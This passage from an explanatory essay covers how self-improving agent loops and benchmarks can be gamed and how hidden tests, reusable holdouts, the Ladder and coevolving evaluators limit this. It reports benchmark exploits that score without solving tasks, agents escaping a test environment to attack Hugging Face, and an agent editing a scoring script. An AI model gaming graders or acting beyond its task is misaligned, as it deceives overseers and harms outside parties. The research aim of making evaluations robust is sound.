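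| Gaps in the scoring logic | Something easier than the task earns full marks |
| Unverified output | The grader relies on results that the candidate can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The candidate has access that it does not need |

BenchJack found 219 flaws. On nine of the ten benchmarks, its programs got nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. On the tenth, a varied collection called AgentBench, they could exploit less than 90% of the tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of the damage. On SWE-bench Verified, one short file made almost every task count as solved.

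Wang and colleagues call these exploits reward hacking. They reserve "cheating" for tricks that a model could not carry out during a normal run, such as altering the agent in advance. The distinction makes less sense for a loop that selects harnesses, because the loop can build such a trick into a candidate before its next test.

The audit shows what a deliberate attacker can achieve, not how often ordinary candidates exploit these flaws. But in a large search, a trick that only 1 candidate in 1,000 finds can decide the result, and some agents work hard to find one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks left their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal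 the answers. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended, and agents joined the attack though they recognised it was outside the scope of their work.

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round of repairs, the original exploits almost never worked, but BenchJack often found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The researchers repeated the attack and repair on these four for up to three rounds. The share fell below 10% on all four and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

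Most of the other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, remained highly exploitable after the first repair. Wang and colleagues blame basic design choices that only a redesign can fix, such as running the candidate and the grader in the same process. Even a share of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. Claude Code powered both the attacks and the repairs, so both may have missed the same flaws.

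## Selecting on tests the candidates never see

Fixing a test seldom removes every fault, but a developer can limit the damage by using two scores. The candidate works towards a *visible score*, which it can check as often as its budget allows. The developer then decides whether to keep the candidate using a *hidden score*, which comes from tasks or data the candidate never sees. In the SpecBench search for a C compiler, selecting by hidden score would have kept the genuine compiler instead of the program that looked up its outputs in a table.

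Hidden tests prevent a candidate from scoring well with a table of stored outputs, because the table is useless on new inputs. But stock phrases that win points from a language-model grader will win points from the same grader on new tasks. A hidden test therefore protects best against cheating if it uses a different grader as well as different data.

### Why a public benchmark can't be the hidden test

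SWE-bench Verified hides its tests from the model during the evaluation, but the model may have seen them in training. Each of the 500 problems comes from a real bug in an open-source Python project. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. The projects, fixes and tests are all on the internet, where AI developers collect training data.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports evidence that models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem with its original repair and tests, then had it question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns to find out what they remembered. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for certain problems. Google's model did so for one problem from only the problem's identification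 code. These results establish that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

The benchmark's tests also had faults. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected correct fixes. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and another 5.1% had other faults.

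OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Near the top, a candidate could therefore gain most easily from prior exposure to requirements that the description doesn't state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled which version of the software had introduced the parameter that the tests required.

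A developer who selects among models on such a benchmark will tend to favour those that remember more of it. In a loop that freezes the model, all candidates share the same memory, but a harness could still win by prompting the model to recall a project's later history. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and says it will invest in privately written tests.

### AIDE²: private grades for AI research agents

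AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, uses private data to select agents that do AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. In the outer loop, another agent improves the code of the research agent:

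1. The outer agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far.
2. The new research agent attempts a fixed set of tasks. On each task, it edits the code, sees a visible score and tries again until it has spent a fixed number of dollars on the language model and on running the code.
3. The research agent chooses one of its solutions to hand in, and AIDE² scores that solution on private data.
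4. The average private score over all tasks is the research agent's grade. The rewrite becomes the new incumbent only if its grade beats the old incumbent's.

The fixed budget prevents an agent from earning a higher grade just by spending more. The tasks covered machine learning, competition-style optimisation problems and harness design, so that a trick for one kind of task would add little to the average. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the research agents on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, and the weights of both models stayed fixed.

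The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites of the original agent. AIDE² accepted seven of them, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human work, got 0.749 on the same tasks. That agent was also the outer agent for the whole run, so the improved agents did not yet write their own successors. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

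AIDE² chose the winner by its grade, so the winner's curse may account for some of the rise. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested two of the accepted versions on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in selection. The table gives the scores with their standard errors:

| Agent | ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | FML-Bench (research code) |
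|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Version 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Version 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Weco's production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both versions beat the original on all four benchmarks, which is good evidence that the loop found real improvements. The final version's results against the production agent are less impressive. It was clearly better on ALE-Bench, where the production agent did no better than the original. It also did much better on WeatherBench 2, but that is a single task with three runs per agent. On the other two benchmarks, the difference is small enough to be chance.

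The main changes in the final version also look useful in general. The original put the full history of its attempts into its prompts, which grew until some runs exceeded the model's limit and stopped. The final version uses short summaries instead. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, which allowed more attempts on the same budget. It also divides its attempts among five strategies, while the original always refined its best solution. But some of the evolved code does nothing. A rule meant to avoid solutions with lucky scores never changed the agent's choice when the researchers replayed it on the outside benchmarks.

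### Did selection on private grades reduce cheating?

Srikanth and colleagues also measured cheating on KernelBench, a kind of task that the loop had not used. As in Zhao and colleagues' earlier study of such graphics-chip programs, the agents saw only how fast each program ran alone, while the hidden test was training a whole AI model. The researchers tested 38 combinations of program and model, and counted a combination as reward hacking if the program was more than 2% faster alone but, in training, lost over half of that speedup or crashed.

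By this measure, the original agent cheated in 55% of cases, version 47 and the production agent each in 39%, and the final version in 32%. The drop from the original agent to the final version, from 21 cases to 12, is more than chance would usually produce if the cases were independent. The final version cheated in only three fewer cases than the production agent, which could easily be luck. The measure is also incomplete, because an agent that never speeds anything up would have a rate of zero.

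The study does not identify which rewrites caused the fall. One possible cause is a standing instruction in the final version's prompts that private data will decide the model's score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalise. Adding only this instruction to the original agent would be an easy way to check, similar to the one-sentence test that Zeng and colleagues used in their audit. If the instruction alone reproduced most of the fall, a developer could get most of the benefit without an eight-day search.

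Weco AI both built and evaluated AIDE², and all the results on outside benchmarks and cheating come from the main run. The separation between agent and test was also incomplete. The outer agent saw the private grades, though not as part of a research agent's own work on a task. The final version also contained a patch for a script that scored one of the tasks on private data. The script had crashed on every test case whenever one failed. The patch was a legitimate repair, but an agent that can change the scoring script could also use that access to inflate its scores.

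Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a private grade had beaten the incumbent on the visible score. A loop that selected on visible scores would have counted them as improvements. Some may really have been improvements, since private grades vary by chance and several rejected rewrites fell short by less than 0.01.

In Zhao and colleagues' study, cheating became more common the longer agents optimised a visible score. The contrast with AIDE² is encouraging, but Zhao and colleagues followed single searches as they grew longer, while Srikanth and colleagues compared different agents with the same number of steps. To show that private scores caused the fall in cheating, someone would have to run AIDE² twice, selecting agents by private scores in one run and by visible scores in the other.

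### How a hidden test wears out

Every decision based on a hidden test reveals something about it. Choosing one of K candidates reveals up to log₂ K bits of information, so keeping the best of 16 reveals up to 4 bits. Accepting or rejecting a single candidate reveals up to 1 bit, so 100 such decisions reveal up to 100 bits. Turing's limit on what a pupil can learn from rewards and punishments applies here too, but the developer wants the candidates to learn as little as possible about the test. Later candidates inherit this information even if they never see a score, because they descend from the ones that were selected.

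Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use this count to limit the damage. If k bits can describe all the past decisions, those decisions can lead to at most 2^k different final candidates. Let β be the chance that the hidden score misleads about any one candidate fixed in advance. The chance that it misleads about the final candidate is then at most 2^k × β. For n pass/fail tasks drawn at random, a standard inequality limits β, which gives

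*chance of an error larger than τ ≤ 2^k × 2e^(−2τ²n)*

Suppose that the developer wants to be 95% sure that the final hidden score is within 5 points of the truth. The formula gives these numbers of tasks:

| What the loop reveals | Bits | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the developer uses the test once | 0 | 740 |
| 99 decisions, with at most 7 acceptances | 34 | 5,400 |
| 100 decisions, with any number of acceptances | 100 | 14,600 |
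| 99 grades with three decimal places | about 990 | 138,000 |

A loop that rarely accepts anything reveals less, because a long series of rejections can be described in few bits. An outer agent that sees grades with three decimal places could learn ten times as much as one that sees only the decisions, because each grade can carry about 10 bits and each decision at most one.

These are worst cases, and real loops use far less of the information. In Hu and Tang's experiments, each of 20 generations kept either the current version or one of four rewrites, and these choices reveal up to 46 bits in total. With 256 tasks, the formula allows an error of about 26 points, but final scores were at most 5 points too high on average.

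Dwork and colleagues show how a careful analyst can still be misled. They simulated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst used half of the examples for training and held out the rest. She kept only the attributes that correlated with the labels in the same way in both halves, then combined 500 of them into one classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out data, although it would do no better than chance on new data. Checking each attribute against the held-out data seemed sensible, but it fitted the classifier to that data.

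### The reusable holdout

To slow down this wear, Dwork and colleagues proposed the *reusable holdout*, an algorithm that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. In their main version, Thresholdout, the analyst has full access to the training data and asks for the accuracy of one classifier after another. The algorithm answers as follows:

1. It calculates the accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
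2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training accuracy. It adds random noise to the threshold so that the analyst can't work out the exact held-out accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out accuracy with some noise added, and reduces a fixed budget by one.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

As long as the analyst's training results are accurate, the algorithm only confirms a number she already has, so she learns almost nothing about the held-out data. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result. When the researchers gave 20 of the attributes a real connection to the labels, the analyst still found a good classifier.

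Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out examples, but the limit on how often the training data can mislead the analyst grows a little more slowly than the square of that number. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticises this second limit and proposes a different method for confirming results.

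To guarantee an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, for 100 questions and a budget of 10, the proof requires about 55 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues note that they did not intend the settings in the proof for direct use, and their experiment worked with different settings and only 10,000 held-out examples. A developer with a few hundred agent tasks can use the method, but the guarantee will not apply.

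In a selection loop, the visible score would replace the training accuracy. This works only if the visible and hidden tasks come from the same source and use the same grader. A trick that fools the grader equally on both sets of tasks would leave no difference between the two scores, so Thresholdout would return the inflated visible score.

### The Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a simpler rule for machine learning competitions, in which participants repeatedly submit predictions and see how well they match hidden labels. The Ladder calculates each submission's error rate on the hidden labels. If this is lower than the best published rate by more than a fixed step, such as 5 points, the Ladder publishes the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it publishes the old best rate again, so the participant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

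The rule works because the published rate can improve only a limited number of times. With a step of η, there can be at most about 1/η improvements, and the full record of t submissions fits into

*(1/η + 2) × log₂(4t/η) bits*

With a step of 5 points, this limit is 285 bits for 100 submissions and 578 bits for a million. A loop that reveals only acceptance or rejection gives away at most 100 bits over 100 decisions, so the Ladder is most useful for very long searches.

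Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the error of the published best score is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden labels. They also prove that no rule can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(log k / n). On an ordinary leaderboard that publishes precise scores, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n).

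An attack shows how this growth happens. A participant submits random answers to a set of yes/no questions, keeps the submissions that score better than 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 400 random submissions and 4,000 hidden labels, the vote would get about 57% of those labels right, but only 50% of any others. When Blum and Hardt tried such an attack, the leaderboard of Kaggle, a company that hosts these competitions, became strongly biased. The Ladder's scores stayed about as accurate as expected for that many random guesses, even though Blum and Hardt had adapted the attack to it. A loop that merges pieces of many high-scoring candidates could bias scores in the same way, even if no one intends to cheat.

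Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition. The ranking hardly changed, and the few differences among the top ten were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred, so the result suggests that the Ladder does little harm but not that it helps in practice. They suggest that competitors who check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already following something like the Ladder, which may be why reused tests sometimes remain reliable.

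A developer can use the Ladder as an acceptance rule by requiring each new candidate to beat the incumbent by a margin. Like other strict rules, it will miss small improvements, in this case those smaller than the margin. The rule also weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of hidden data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A loop with many separate lineages, each with its own incumbent, has the same problem.

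### Is the search worth its cost?

Even an accurate hidden score shows only that the final candidate is better than the first. The developer could have spent the same computation on *test-time scaling*, which means using more computation on each task, for example by making several attempts and keeping the best. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) argues that harness evolution should be compared with test-time scaling. It gives both methods the same amount of feedback and computation, and also tests evolved harnesses on unused tasks from the same benchmark. According to Hu and Tang's summary, evolved harnesses did not consistently beat test-time scaling.

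Suppose that an agent solves 40% of tasks in one attempt and that its attempts are independent. If feedback shows which attempts succeeded, three attempts solve 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of tasks. For those tasks, two extra attempts would be better than a loop that used the same resources to raise the agent's success rate from 40% to 60%.

The longer the developer uses the harness, the better evolution compares with extra attempts, because evolution takes a fixed number of runs while extra attempts add runs with every new task. A search that takes 10,000 runs is equivalent to 100 extra attempts per task over 100 tasks, but only one extra attempt per 100 tasks over a million tasks. Extra attempts also require a reliable way to recognise a success, which may not exist outside the benchmark. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether the evolved harness keeps its advantage on new tasks.

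*Evo-Bench* (2026) found that harnesses evolved by two language models improved steadily as the budget rose from 24 to 48 hours. A longer search can therefore help, but simply making more attempts also tends to solve more tasks as the budget grows. AIDE² provides better evidence for evolution, because even its original agent makes repeated attempts and receives feedback. The evolved versions beat it on new tasks, with the same dollar budget on three benchmarks and the same number of steps on the fourth. The comparison leaves out the cost of the eight-day search.

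### A candidate's value as a parent

A hidden score measures how well a candidate does its tasks, but candidates in a loop are also starting points for later ones, and the highest scorer may not produce the best descendants. Suppose agent P scores 60 and its first three descendants score 54, 57 and 57, while agent Q scores 55 and its first three score 61, 64 and 67. A loop that ranks agents by their own scores will choose P over Q for further development, although Q's line is more promising. P's design may be hard to improve, while Q's code may be cleaner and easier to extend.

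*Darwin Gödel Machine* assumes that the two roles largely coincide, arguing that rewriting one's own code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. This is plausible, but repairing a known fault in someone else's software is different from thinking of a useful new feature for an agent.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system from the Saudi university KAUST, instead judges a parent agent by its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the system's measure, *clade-level meta-productivity*, which combines the performance of all an agent's descendants. Under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would provably be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, which relies on proofs instead of tests.

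Nobody knows the true value when choosing a parent, because most of the descendants don't exist yet. A new agent has none, and a few early descendants may be unrepresentative. Faults in the test also distort the measure. If an agent passes on a trick that works on the test, its descendants will all score well and make it look like an excellent parent.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested how well an agent improves other agents. In their *ignition test*, version 47 and Weco's production agent each served as the outer agent for three runs of 50 steps, all starting from version 47's code. The final grades averaged 0.780 for version 47's runs and 0.782 for the production agent's. On average, version 47's runs got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent's, but the runs varied too much for three of each to show whether version 47 was really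 faster.

Version 47 had beaten the production agent by about 200 points on ALE-Bench, but it showed no clear advantage as an improver. The test is too small to rule out an advantage, and Srikanth and colleagues consider a decisive test too expensive. It would need more runs, with the final agent from each tested on the outside benchmarks.

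## Tests that change as the candidates improve

A hidden test becomes less reliable as the loop reuses its tasks. To avoid this, a developer can draw new tasks from a generator or let the tests evolve along with the candidates. Both methods make memorised answers useless. They also make scores harder to interpret, because a score can rise when the tests get easier.

### Fresh tasks from a generator

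A *generator* is a program that can produce any number of tasks of one kind. Legg and Veness's sampled test uses one to produce random programs as environments.

The generator must have the correct answer to every task it produces. The easiest way to ensure this is to start from the answer. For example, a program can insert a fault into working software, have the candidate repair it, and grade the repair with the software's own tests.

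A changing test also has to control difficulty. A candidate that solves 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones will score 64% on average if 60 of 100 tasks are easy, but 56% if only 40 are. The developer can compare candidates within a generation fairly by giving them all the same new tasks, and can compare generations by keeping the mix of difficulties constant.

Finally, the tasks must not share a shortcut. If the program always creates faults by deleting one line, candidates can learn to look only for missing lines. New tasks from the same program don't expose this, because the shortcut works on them too. The networks that alternated between eating and not eating exploited this kind of shortcut. A developer can look for such shortcuts by testing the winner on real faults or on tasks from a different generator. People can also design new kinds of task by hand, as they did for ARC-AGI-3,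 but this is slow.

### Generated tests without an answer key

Some abilities, such as giving emotional support, can't be graded against an answer key. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well language models give this support. Language models wrote 30 scenarios for each of seven topics, such as grief and loneliness, and a filter removed the poor ones. Other language models then graded the resulting conversations on several dimensions, each from 1 to 10.

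The list of dimensions also evolved. In each generation, a language model proposed three changes, such as adding a dimension or a scenario. The program accepted the best of them only if it raised

*F = discrimination × reliability × transfer × orthogonality*

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. Discrimination measures how well the test separates models, reliability measures how stable the grades are between runs, transfer measures how well the test works on unused scenarios, and orthogonality measures how little the dimensions overlap. The factors are multiplied, so, as with the geometric mean, high factors can't easily compensate for a very low one.

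Over 11 generations, the program accepted seven changes and the list grew from seven dimensions to 11. The test showed a weakness that an average would have hidden. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 at knowing when not to give advice, but its average over the original nine dimensions was only 0.32 lower. When Huang and colleagues graded the same replies on the evolved list, the drop was 2.53.

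It is less clear that the test measures good emotional support. Grades from a panel of five models were consistent, with a correlation of about 0.84. But the correlation with human ratings of real conversations was only about 0.40, or 0.15 by another measure that handles ties better. F does not require a dimension to measure something valuable. For example, reply length could reliably separate models on new scenarios even if longer replies were no better.

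### Hillis's sorting networks

Unlike a generator, evolving tests can respond to the candidates' weaknesses. Hillis (1990) tried this with sorting networks in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. A *sorting network* is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. For example, a network can sort three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again.

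Hillis wanted to find a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons, that could sort 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. Researchers had reduced the number from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969, which was still the record. Hillis placed 65,536 networks on a grid. He started each with 32 comparisons shared by most of the best networks then known, and filled in the rest at random. In each generation, he scored the networks on random lists, kept the better half and bred neighbours with one another.

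The best network from these runs needed 65 comparisons. After the first few generations, almost all viable networks passed most of the tests, so the scores did little to show which was better. The three-number network shows why random tests become uninformative. Without its last comparison, it still sorts seven of the eight possible lists of 0s and 1s, and fails only on 1, 1, 0.

Hillis then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and its score was the number of lists that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. When a network with a fault became common, lists that exposed the fault scored highly and spread. The best network now needed only 61 comparisons. Runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites were still changing after tens of thousands and needed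 fewer tests per network.

Hillis reports that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but gives only the best results, not how much the results varied. A later study, Pagie and Mitchell's *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search* (2002), also found that evolving the tests helped. Pagie and Mitchell traced the benefit to tests that exploited the weaknesses of poor strategies, but found evidence that such tests can make the good strategies less general.

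A sorting network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s sorts every list of numbers, so 65,536 lists are enough to verify a 16-number network completely. Most developers have no such check and need another way to tell whether the evolving tests are good.

### When a few tests can replace all of them

De Jong and Pollack (2004), in *Ideal evaluation from coevolution*, worked out when a small set of tests can replace all possible tests. They say candidate A *dominates* candidate B if A does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. If each does better on some test, neither dominates.

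A test distinguishes candidate A from candidate B if A does better on it than B. A set of tests is *complete* for a group of candidates if, for any two candidates A and B in the group, whenever some possible test distinguishes A from B, at least one test in the set does too.

An earlier paper, de Jong and Pollack's *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, gives an example with three candidates and three tests:

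| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Candidate 2 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Candidate 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Candidate 3 dominates candidate 1, but neither dominates candidate 2, which is the only one that passes test 3. Candidate 2 fails the other two tests, so a loop without test 3 would discard it. The three tests make five of the six possible distinctions between the candidates. They are complete if there is no test that candidate 1 would pass and candidate 3 would fail.

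A complete set needs at most one test for each ordered pair of candidates. That is fewer than n² tests for n candidates, and no more than 9,900 for 100 candidates, even if the number of possible tests is infinite. The set can be much smaller. *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, an article on de Jong's website, describes a small version of the game Nim with nine distinct opponents, where a player's position on two dimensions determines its results against all nine.

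De Jong and Pollack prove that candidate A dominates candidate B on a complete set of tests if and only if A dominates B in the underlying abilities. They assume that one candidate is better than another at some ability if and only if it does better on some possible test. If A dominated B on the complete set but B were better at some ability, B would do better on some possible test. The complete set would then have to contain a test on which B does better, which contradicts A's dominance. The converse follows in the same way.

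This assumption fails when a candidate does better on a test through a loophole or luck, without being better at anything. Completeness also applies only to the current candidates, so new candidates may need new tests. Dominance doesn't settle trade-offs, so a developer who has to drop candidate 2 or 3 still needs a rule for deciding which abilities matter more.

### Rewarding tests for the distinctions they make

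Nobody can search all possible tests for a complete set, but tests can evolve towards one. Hillis rewarded a test for making networks fail. De Jong and Pollack instead rewarded it for distinguishing between candidates. In their algorithm, DELPHI, a new test replaces its parent only if it makes all the parent's distinctions and at least one more. A new candidate replaces an old one only if it dominates the old one on the current tests.

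DELPHI was tested on artificial problems where each candidate was a list of numbers and the goal was to raise all of them. In the hardest version, each candidate had five numbers and each test checked only one. Of the mutations that raised a number, 86% lowered another, usually by more than the gain, so a loop could easily keep raising some numbers while the others fell.

On average over 100 runs, DELPHI and a variant with a stricter rule for replacing candidates steadily raised even the lowest number over 1,000 generations. The methods that let a new test replace tests other than its parent neglected at least one number, probably because they lost the tests that checked it. This supports keeping a variety of tests, but the problems involved no luck and had no loopholes. If candidates' results vary by chance, a test that works like a coin toss also seems to make many distinctions between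 them, so the developer would have to repeat each test before rewarding it.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

A program can easily check whether a list is sorted, but not whether a scientific paper is good. To judge work like scientific papers, the developer needs a learned grader, which candidates may learn to exploit. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the grader evolve along with the candidates. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

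The system extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by the success of their descendants. Each candidate is a folder of code that contains agents for the task, such as writing papers, an *evaluator* that grades such work, and an agent that rewrites the code. The search runs in periods called *epochs*:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades the work of every candidate.
2. The rewriting agents produce new candidates, including new evaluators. The system scores these evaluators on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known labels, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
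3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best result on the anchor becomes the frozen evaluator for the next epoch. The current one stays if there is a tie.
4. If the evaluator changes, the system deletes all grades that depended on the old one. It keeps the work itself and regrades it only when the search returns to that candidate.

The "best result" is a cautious estimate of accuracy, set low enough that the evaluator's true accuracy should exceed it with 95% probability. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets about 0.64, while one that is right on 80 of 100 gets about 0.73. Using this estimate reduces the winner's curse, because a lucky result on a few examples isn't enough to win.

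The criterion changes only between epochs so that all current grades are comparable. Suppose a lenient evaluator accepts 16 of writer A's 20 papers, and its strict successor accepts 12 of writer B's 20. If the strict evaluator would have accepted only 8 of A's, B is the better writer, but a search that mixed the grades would prefer A. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old grades after the criterion changed, the ranking of candidates stayed almost the same.

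Infrequent changes also save computation. The epochs end after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. With a budget of 12,288 evaluations, the system regrades at most about 25,000 results in total. Regrading everything after each evaluation could require about 75 million regrades.

### What the Red Queen experiments measured

The baseline, HGM-H, uses the same kind of search but keeps its evaluators fixed. The table gives the results of the best candidates on tasks that played no part in the search:

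| Work | Measure | HGM-H | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (DeepSWE) | Share of 28 tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Coding (Polyglot) | Share of 166 tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Writing papers | Share that four AI reviewers accepted | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Writing proofs | Average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding results are weak evidence. The difference is two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot, which could easily be chance. Both systems had the benchmark's tests, but only the Red Queen system also had a code reviewer, so any real advantage could come from having a reviewer at all, whether or not it evolves.

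The gain in paper acceptance is much larger. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search, but acceptance still rises from about 26% to 44% when that reviewer is excluded. However, all four reviewers are language models, and no human reviewed the papers. The writers may have learned to produce papers that language models accept, which are not necessarily good papers.

For proofs, the advantage depends partly on the system's own grader. Without that grader, the Red Queen prover averages 4.03 on a test of only 20 problems, ahead of HGM-H (3.60) but about level with a fixed, human-designed prover (4.08).

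Iacob and colleagues also ran the proof search with a fixed evaluator while letting the code of both provers and graders evolve. This is a better test of whether changing the evaluator helps. The full system's prover scored 3.60 and the fixed-evaluator run's prover scored 3.05, but the uncertainty was about a point in either direction. The results are encouraging for tasks without an answer key, but they don't establish how much of the gain comes from changing the evaluator.

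### Cycles

Evolving tests can fail while the scores look normal. Bader-Natal and Pollack note in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* that such failures are hard to detect because there may be no outside measure of performance. The developer can get such a measure from a *reference test*, a fixed set of tasks used rarely and never for selection.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how progress can go in a circle. If most candidates play rock, tests that play paper spread. Candidates then switch to scissors, tests switch to rock, and candidates switch to paper. Once tests switch to scissors, the candidates' third change takes them back to rock, even though they learned to beat the current tests each time.

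Coding agents could do the same by forgetting. Suppose each agent can handle only two of three file formats, A, B and C. When most agents handle A and B, the tests concentrate on C. New agents learn C but lose A, so the tests move to A. Scores on the current tests keep jumping from 0 to 100%, while scores on a reference test that covers all three formats equally stay at 67%.

An archive can prevent this by keeping old tests that still reveal differences between candidates. De Jong's *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* describes one that keeps both candidates and tests, accepts any improvement it can detect, and never gets worse. The drawback is that new candidates have to take the old tests too.

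### Tests that no longer separate the candidates

If a test scores a point for each candidate that fails it, the highest-scoring tests are those that no candidate can pass. Suppose four coding agents can repair 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of ordinary faults, but the evolved tests contain only faults that none of them can repair. All four agents score zero, so the loop picks parents at random. Researchers call this *disengagement*, and it also happens when the tests are so easy that every agent passes them.

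In one run of the Red Queen experiments, with a smaller language model and a fixed reviewer, the reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's papers, so it could no longer tell a better writer from a worse one.

When candidates get identical scores, they may be equally capable, or the tests may be failing to distinguish them. A developer can find out which by also giving them a reference test with tasks of varied difficulty. In the example, the reference test would still rank the four agents correctly, so the developer would know that the evolved tests are at fault.

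One remedy is to reward tests less for defeating every candidate. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) tried this on sorting networks and found that milder tests, which it calls parasites, can help. Rewarding a test for each pair of candidates it separates, where one passes and the other fails, has a similar effect. If k of 10 candidates pass, the test separates k × (10 − k) pairs. That is 25 pairs if half of them pass, 9 if one passes and none if they all fail.

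### Evaluators that drift

An evaluator that changes repeatedly can drift towards approving whatever the candidates already do. The risk is greatest when candidates supply their own graders, since a candidate with a lenient grader gets a higher score. The Red Queen system avoids this by using one evaluator for all candidates and choosing the next evaluator by its results on the anchor.

Small changes to an evaluator can add up when developers check each new version only against the previous one. Suppose each new evaluator agrees with its predecessor on 95% of accept-or-reject decisions. If the disagreements are independent, the tenth replacement will agree with the original on only about 67%. Comparing every evaluator with the same human labels would reveal the drift.

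The anchor has to be large enough, though. If each evaluator's measured accuracy is within η points of its true accuracy on the anchor, each replacement can lower the true accuracy by at most 2η points, or 6 points when η is 3. Scoring every evaluator on the whole anchor removes this error, but the anchor is still only a sample of the work.

A reference test also misses drift on kinds of work it doesn't contain. The HGM-H reviewer was the most accurate on papers with known conference decisions, at 88%, yet it accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as the human-written ones. The reference test could not detect this leniency because it contained only human-written papers.

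Iacob and colleagues tried to correct this leniency by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of AI-written papers and 32% of human-written ones, but its accuracy on the human-written papers was only 80%. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups are equally good, which nobody had checked. To find out, people would have to judge a sample of the candidates' latest work.

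### The cost of a reference test

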